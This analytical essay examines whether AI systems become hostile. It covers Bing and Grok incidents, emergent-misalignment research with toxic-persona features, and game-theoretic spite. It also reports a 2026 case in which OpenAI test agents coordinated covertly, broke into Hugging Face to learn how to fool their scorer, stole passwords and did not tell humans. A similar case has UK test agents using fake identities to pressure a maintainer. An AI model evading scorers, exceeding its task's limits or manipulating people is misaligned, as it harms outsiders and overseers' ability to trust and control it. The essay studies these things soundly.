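In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. For a short time it threatened users, acted jealous of a user's wife and started arguments about the date, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*. GeekWire reported that one conversation unsettled the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep afterward. Microsoft admitted in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers in the wrong tone. According to Windows Central's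 *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company said that very long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the user's tone.

On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologized and blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that this instruction led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones.

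Both companies had a commercial reason to blame the circumstances rather than the model, but their explanations are plausible because it is easy to get a chatbot to perform hatred. PJ Media describes a September 2026 exchange in which a user asked Grok whether AIs would kill everyone, and Grok denied it. When the user told it to argue against its own answer and be "super harsh", it called humans "emotional parasites" and promised to wipe them out. Only the insults and its promise to laugh expressed hatred. Its stated motives, that humans use up resources and would become an obstacle, mostly come from the indifference account.

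### A model trained on bad code

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues produced results that a hostile user or a bad instruction can't explain. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued its training on a small, specialized set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that had a security flaw. None of the examples were about killing people or taking over the world.

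The model learned to write insecure code about 80 percent of the time, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. It advised a user fed up with their husband to have him killed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Scott Alexander adds that it told a bored user to try random expired medications and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. Betley and his colleagues called this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training the model in one narrow kind of bad behavior had made it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

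Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), written when the study appeared in Nature, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20 percent, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the 20 percent comes from eight questions the researchers chose afterward because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. It also varies widely with the model and the training data.

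| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Nothing further | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on the chosen questions, 6% on the fixed ones |
| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | About 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bad medical advice | 0 to 9% |

The figures for Alibaba's Qwen models come from a separate study by James Chua and colleagues, so they are only roughly comparable with the figures for GPT-4o.

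Betley's team also ran a control in which the user said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to supply it, but its other answers stayed normal, which shows that the code itself was not enough to cause the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code had no such effect either. The two insecure versions differ in what the answers imply about their writer, who is helping a teacher on request in the control but secretly sabotaging a stranger's program in the original.

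A rough calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that a well-meaning programmer would leave an unannounced flaw in 1 percent of answers and a malicious one in 50 percent, and that the odds of the writer being malicious start at 1 to 10,000. Each flawed answer multiplies those odds by 50. After three of them, the odds are

50³ : 10,000 = 12.5 : 1

in favor of malice. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it equally often, and the odds would not move. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate odds like this, but it does adjust the model to make the training answers more likely, and adopting the outlook of a saboteur is one way to do that.

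### The toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such an outlook inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared each feature's average activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activity had increased, and steered the model with each of these, much as Anthropic later did with emotion vectors.

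Ten features strongly influenced misaligned answers, and the researchers named the strongest "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it answer like a cartoonish villain, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it made their malicious answers much rarer. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, such as mock advice recommending reckless schemes.

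Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including nasty ones, from its early training on human text. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens the nasty characters because imitating them makes the bad answers more likely, and the model also shows the rest of their behavior. One model fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

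Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. When the researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned too. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the model must have learned most of how a villain talks before this training. One model trained this way mentioned having a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

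The effect was easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the number that had caused the problem, cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, cut them to 0.5 percent. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, saw emergent misalignment as good news. If a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good, without anyone having to teach it each value separately. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

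### What the studies of 2026 added

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and found the effect in both runs for only two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. They measured it by asking the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code, and with "end the friendship" after training on secure code.

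These two models were also among the largest, and across all the models tested, size and misalignment were correlated (0.67). This counts against the idea that more capable minds are safer, although size is only a rough measure of capability and a larger model may simply be quicker to infer what kind of person writes the training examples. The models mostly learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven affected runs the researchers could have stopped training early and kept at least 90 percent of the skill with no detectable misalignment.

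Researchers still disagree about the cause. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most, which suggests that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training rather than bringing out malice. A result from Wang and colleagues counts against this. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. If the loss of safety training were the only cause, this version should have changed less, because it had so little to lose. But it had still learned to be helpful, and fine-tuning may have weakened that.

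*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes the idea of a "malicious persona" as vague and too dependent on subjective ways of manipulating a model's internal activity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterward. This finding fits the persona account fairly well because it implies that the model's existing associations determine where the bad behavior spreads, but it doesn't show that those associations form a character.

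The measurements are also unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work in which different judges gave the same answers substantially different scores, and the usual test could not distinguish a misaligned model from one that had merely become less competent. The journalist Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes follow-up research in which models picked up violent tendencies from text written by other models, even though the text never mentioned violence. Filtering hateful material out of training data may therefore not be enough to keep hatred out of a model.

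### Malice or imitation?

A single nasty answer is poor evidence that a model wants to hurt anyone for the sake of it. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or if it recommended something illegal or unethical. Suggesting a bank robbery would therefore count, even though the model may not wish the bank's customers any harm.

The best evidence that the models are imitating malicious characters is that the features involved respond to fictional villains and sarcasm, whereas real ill will is rarely comical. The hostility is also easy to reverse, but this is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems, because a drug that removed a man's hatred of his neighbor in an afternoon wouldn't show that he had never hated him.

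A model's statements about itself are also a poor guide to what it will do. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that an OpenAI model, while summarizing its progress on a coding task, added a note telling itself "You do not answer to corporations or governments". The model then resumed the task, and OpenAI saw no difference in its behavior.

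Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, came closer to measuring character. They strengthened features linked to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and gave it scenarios it had not seen before. Its answers became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but it remained just as good at working out what other people feel. This combination is typical of people with these traits. A model can therefore understand suffering and still recommend cruelty, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. However, the study measured the model's answers to questionnaires and scenarios, not its actions.

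As with the blackmail, the victim is no better off if the hatred is only role-play, but the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the harm. A model imitating a villain depends on cues, so it may stop when the conversation changes. It may also do something pointless, such as announcing its plan, because villains in stories do. An agent with a lasting wish to hurt people would have a reason to hide that wish and keep looking for opportunities.

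Some bad behavior depends on cues. In August 2026, Anthropic trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the normal version when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It helped with such requests only if the prompt said it would be graded. Alexander suspects that, as with the code for a security class, the model had an innocent explanation for its cheating and so didn't have to think of itself as a villain. This dependence on cues is still a practical problem, because an agent in real use may encounter the cue at any time.

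### Spite

Economists and game theorists have a more exact way to describe the wish to harm. An agent is spiteful if it maximizes

U = own payoff − λ × the other's payoff,

where λ is greater than zero. If λ is zero, the agent is indifferent, and if it is negative, the agent is benevolent, because it then counts the other's gain as partly its own. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, give a broader definition that covers any agent motivated to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. It includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group.

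In a game from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model has to give up some of its own points to act on spite. Two players start with 100 points each, and each decides whether to give the other 50. The game doubles any points given. The model gives and its partner doesn't, leaving the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing.

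| λ | Value of doing nothing | Value of paying | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 44 | Do nothing |
| 0.1 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 44 − 17 = 27 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | 50 − 100 = −50 | 44 − 85 = −41 | Pay |

The agent gives up 6 points to cause the other a loss, which the agent values at 30λ, so it does this whenever λ is greater than 0.2. It ends up with fewer points, and its only gain is the other's loss.

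A real player who pays in this game may be reacting to the partner's selfishness rather than being spiteful in general. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave language models a similar choice as bystanders. One player divided 30 points with another, and the model could give up some of its own points to wipe out the first player's earnings. The study concludes that the models put emotion ahead of keeping their own points when they enforce fairness. Many people would call this justice, and it is closer to revenge on a stranger's behalf than to a wish to see everyone lose.

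*neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models for something like envy and found evidence of a less principled motive. Llama-4-Maverick often made choices that reduced its peer's payoff. It also began to grab more aggressively when it fell behind, as the insecurity claim would predict. But Mistral-Small cooperated throughout, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same option in every round, whether or not they were behind.

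Spite would also make wars harder to avoid. Macé and colleagues explain that a spiteful agent is less averse to a war that destroys both sides' resources, because it values the other side's losses. In the earlier example, war over a prize worth 100 was worth 60 to A and 10 to B, and both preferred any split that gave A between 60 and 90. If both sides have a λ of 0.5, war is worth 60 − 0.5 × 10 = 55 to A, and A needs at least 70 of the prize to do as well by settling, since 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 55. By the same reasoning, B will now let A have no more than 80, so the bargaining range shrinks from 30 to 10. At a λ of 1 it is a single point, and above that no peaceful split satisfies both sides. Fearon's argument that rational parties can always find a settlement they prefer to war assumes that neither values the other's losses.

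### How training could produce it

Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could select for spite, and none of them requires the AI to be afraid or inferior.

Rewarding agents for doing better than others can favor agents that harm their rivals. Suppose an agent can either gain 3 points or give up 1 point to make its rival lose 5. The first option is better if developers score each agent on its own points. But if they keep whichever agent has the larger lead, the first option is worth 3 and the second is worth −1 + 5 = 4, so training favors the agent that harms its rival. Scoring agents by their lead is the same as using the spite formula with a λ of 1.

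Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are slightly different. If the agent's payoff is r, the other's is −r, and the formula becomes

U = r − λ(−r) = (1 + λ)r.

The agent does best by maximizing r whatever its λ, so a spiteful player and an indifferent one play identically. Training on the game therefore doesn't favor spite over indifference, but it can't distinguish them either. A model might learn to win or to make the other player lose, and the difference would show only later, in situations where both sides could gain.

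Spite can also be useful as a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is known to enjoy crashes will usually win, because the other driver swerves. Training on many such games could select for spiteful agents, but only if the other players can tell what those agents want.

Vengefulness could develop unnoticed during training. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Nobody betrays anyone, so nobody carries out the punishment, and training never corrects it for being too harsh. The flaw would appear only after release, when somebody broke an agreement. A model could also learn retaliation from imitating people, who often take revenge even when they will never meet the offender again.

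Developers already use training of roughly these kinds. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models to reason by having them play zero-sum games against themselves. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains them for social games in which the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (2025), models compete to answer prompts, and the winner gains reputation while the loser loses it. But relative scores select for harm only if an agent can harm its rival. A model in SPARTA wins mainly by writing a better answer, because it can't spoil its rival's.

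The evidence that such training produces spite is weak. Macé and colleagues offer an argument supported by analogies with human evolution, but no published experiment seems to have measured a language model's λ before and after competitive training. The researchers admit that nobody knows how an advanced AI's final goals would relate to what it learned early on, and that a general wish to harm everyone is rare even among humans. The argument is still a reason to consider some easy precautions, such as scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank and replacing zero-sum games with cooperative tasks that teach the same skills.

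### Hostility without fear, and worse than indifference

Nobody had threatened GPT-4o, insulted it or planned to replace it when it recommended murder. Its fine-tuning had consisted of flawed computer programs. A defender of the insecurity claim could reply that the model learned its hatred from human writing by people who were frightened or humiliated, which may be true of much hateful writing. But the reassuring argument is that a machine would be safe because it would have no fear itself, and a model can copy hostility without the original motive, much as children often pick up their parents' prejudices without having suffered whatever first made the parents bitter.

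The claim that violence is wasteful doesn't apply to spite either. The player who gives up 6 points to destroy 30 looks wasteful only to someone who puts no value on the destruction, and greater ability would help such a player destroy the same 30 points while giving up fewer of their own.

Models that voice hatred are less of a problem for the indifference account than for the argument that hostility requires fear or inferiority, because the indifference account explains how an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. But Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves people best fits a machine whose goals don't refer to people at all. Language models learn from text full of human feelings about other humans, and some also train against opponents. Their goals might well refer to people, in either a friendly or a hostile way.

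A spiteful AI, unlike an indifferent one, would have a reason to pursue people who were out of its way. It might also prefer to keep them alive, since dead people have no preferences left to frustrate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, therefore hopes that if an AI ends up with the wrong goals, it will be indifferent to people rather than malicious.

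## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The attack caused real damage, whereas a chatbot that recommends murder has usually only produced text. Investigators later read the reasoning the agents wrote as they planned and carried out the attack, so the case also offers some evidence of motive.

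### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software through one specified flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards turned off to measure the most they could do. It intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

The fullest account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents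 joined the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the Hugging Face server workers that process users' datasets, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. Most of the leading agents stopped early on July 12, apparently because something outside the agents ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the others the next day. OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

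### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had a task that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the test's 898, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the software. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show this.

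Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model could assign an agent more than one motive.

| What the agent hoped for | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
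| Anything useful it might come across | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| A way to reset the software it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues therefore judge that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers to copy. Wijk and colleagues' account fits better with the fact that many agents were already sure their task had no solution. But the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt could reveal both how the scorer worked and an answer to copy.

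On either account, the agents broke in to get a passing score. They were after the data and weren't trying to harm Hugging Face, so the company's repair work was a side effect. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and passwords had different tasks, so their shared interest in these resources is also a small real example of instrumental convergence.

The attack was also unnecessary. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents were trying to evade, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

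### Hostility, fear and concern for others

None of the motives in the table is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as fairly cautious while it mapped what it could do. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing there was no malicious intent, but he was talking about OpenAI as a company. One of the angrier passages that Wijk and colleagues describe is about another agent, which had apparently overwritten some shared work.

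There is also little sign that the agents feared shutdown. Unlike the models in the blackmail tests, they faced no threat of replacement, and each run would end whether the agent passed or failed. Some agents agreed to experiments that could crash their runs or end them early. Most of these agents had little time left or thought they had already ruined their chances by looking at the flag. One that still had plenty of time decided that its prospects were close to zero anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The coffee robot would likewise accept being shut down once staying on no longer helped it fetch the coffee.

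A few agents were more reluctant. One wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. This hesitation seems to have been about losing a chance to pass, and was unrelated to the decision to attack Hugging Face.

A defender of the insecurity claim could argue that an agent with an impossible task is threatened by failure and perhaps desperate. The situation resembles the programming test in which Claude's "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt. Something similar may have happened here, but OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not run or steer it.

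The agents showed some concern for people, though it rarely changed what they did. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and chose not to do either, but it kept using stolen passwords. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. A more typical agent recognized that the attack was outside the limits of its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

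The agents' reasoning shows that many of them regarded their work as cheating. Fortune had suggested that they might not have, in an article published a month before the two investigations. Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did. One thought that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its job.

Strictly speaking, the agent that spared the servers was not indifferent, but it lost nothing by sparing them, whereas leaving Hugging Face alone would have meant giving up what looked like a promising way to pass. The agents were much more generous to each other. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores and took risks to help agents with other tasks. OpenAI thinks they learned to seek out collaborators because its training rewarded teamwork. Training had evidently produced something like care, but it mostly benefited other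 agents.

### Can written reasoning reveal a motive?

A model can write a false account of its motives, but these agents had little obvious reason to. They thought the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning, and they wrote openly and in detail about forging evidence to deceive it. It would be odd if they had hidden a hatred of Hugging Face while doing so. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents trying to disguise their reasoning and found none.

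However, the reasons an agent wrote down, though candid, may describe what it was doing without fully explaining why. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something interesting, and some joined with hardly any deliberation. This looks more like habit than calculation, and OpenAI's review of the research model's training supports that interpretation. During one training run, the model increasingly probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use, and it sometimes received a reward for this.

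The agents' actions fit the aims they had stated in writing, since they looked for test data and records. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An attacker who wanted to hurt the company would have had no reason to lose interest at that point.

The investigation has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had given malicious code a misleading description. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they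 warn that the summaries may be too charitable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain actions that agents faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The 12 searches of the full set of transcripts covered deception, cheating and help for other agents, but none was specifically for ill will or fear of shutdown, so they could have missed a few hostile agents. But if hostility had been a common motive, it should have appeared among the 100 agents' reasons, since the classification wasn't limited to a fixed list of answers.

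### Fake identities in a British test

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to an AISI blog post quoted in Cyber Daily, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. The institute counted 19 such actions, of which Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

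Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real-world harm.

The agents again appear to have been trying to finish the task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says they acted while trying to complete the challenge, and that their behavior was more severe than the institute had anticipated. The maintainer was in their way only because he or she could reject the code.

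The agents that attacked Hugging Face directed most of their deception at automated systems, and one of them vetoed an email to a researcher as manipulative, whereas agents in the British test tried to manipulate a particular person. The restraint in the first case therefore did not predict behavior in the second, although the two tests had different instructions and involved mostly different models.

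### Was it just a badly designed test?

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. This view has considerable support. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, turned off safeguards and left them a service they could exploit. Its later experiments found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI uses the instructions and software of its public products. The British agents also worked under unusual conditions. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI lists five possible contributing factors, including disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online.

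If these conditions caused the attack, it may reveal little about a more carefully trained and deployed superintelligence. These agents were also far from superintelligent, so their behavior can't show what goals a much more capable machine would have.

But bad test design is only part of the explanation. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but it doesn't explain why the agent gives so little weight to a company that has nothing to do with the test. ExploitGym's instructions also explicitly limited the agents to the specified flaw, and the agents spent days trying to get around that limit.

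Similar behavior had already appeared in ordinary tasks. In May, an agent in training needed a spreadsheet's linked files but had no internet access, so it tried to break through the restriction. Another agent needed a missing protein database and used someone's exposed Hugging Face password to look for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

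The case also bears on Pinker's argument that engineers would test a powerful machine and that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant. OpenAI was testing its models, and the test led to the harm. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents knew what their developers wanted and acted against it, which is possible under the orthogonality thesis but hard to explain under Pinker's account of intelligence.

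The two readings are compatible because the faulty test gave the agents a motive and an opportunity, and their weak concern for outsiders let them act. The case supports the claim that capable systems can do deliberate harm without hatred. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so or how far they would go. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

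### Did greater capability reduce the harm?

Less capable agents would probably have tried to cheat and failed. The agent with the spreadsheet could not reach the internet on May 8, but by May 26 others had, partly by using information from an earlier message board. In July, the agents discovered previously unknown flaws and combined their findings. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. More reasoning did not lead agents back to the intended task, since OpenAI found that those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the message board.

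Training made the research model more capable, but it also rewarded some of the bad habits that led to the attack, so comparing this model with weaker ones does not isolate the effect of capability. A model with the same abilities and better training might have reported that its task was impossible.

The efficiency claim fits the attack slightly better. The attack gained the agents nothing they needed, so a more capable agent that understood the scorer better would have left Hugging Face alone and submitted the flag it already had. OpenAI would then have recorded a success on a task the agent had not done, and the cheating would have been harder to notice.

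The agents considered consequences, but mainly those for themselves. One gave up a plan to tamper with the scorer because it put the chance of spoiling its own task at more than 10 percent. Attacking Hugging Face carried no comparable risk. In the terms of the coffee robot example, the probability of retaliation was close to zero as far as the agents could tell, and nothing else in the test penalized them for the harm. An agent better at avoiding detection would have had even less reason to hold back.
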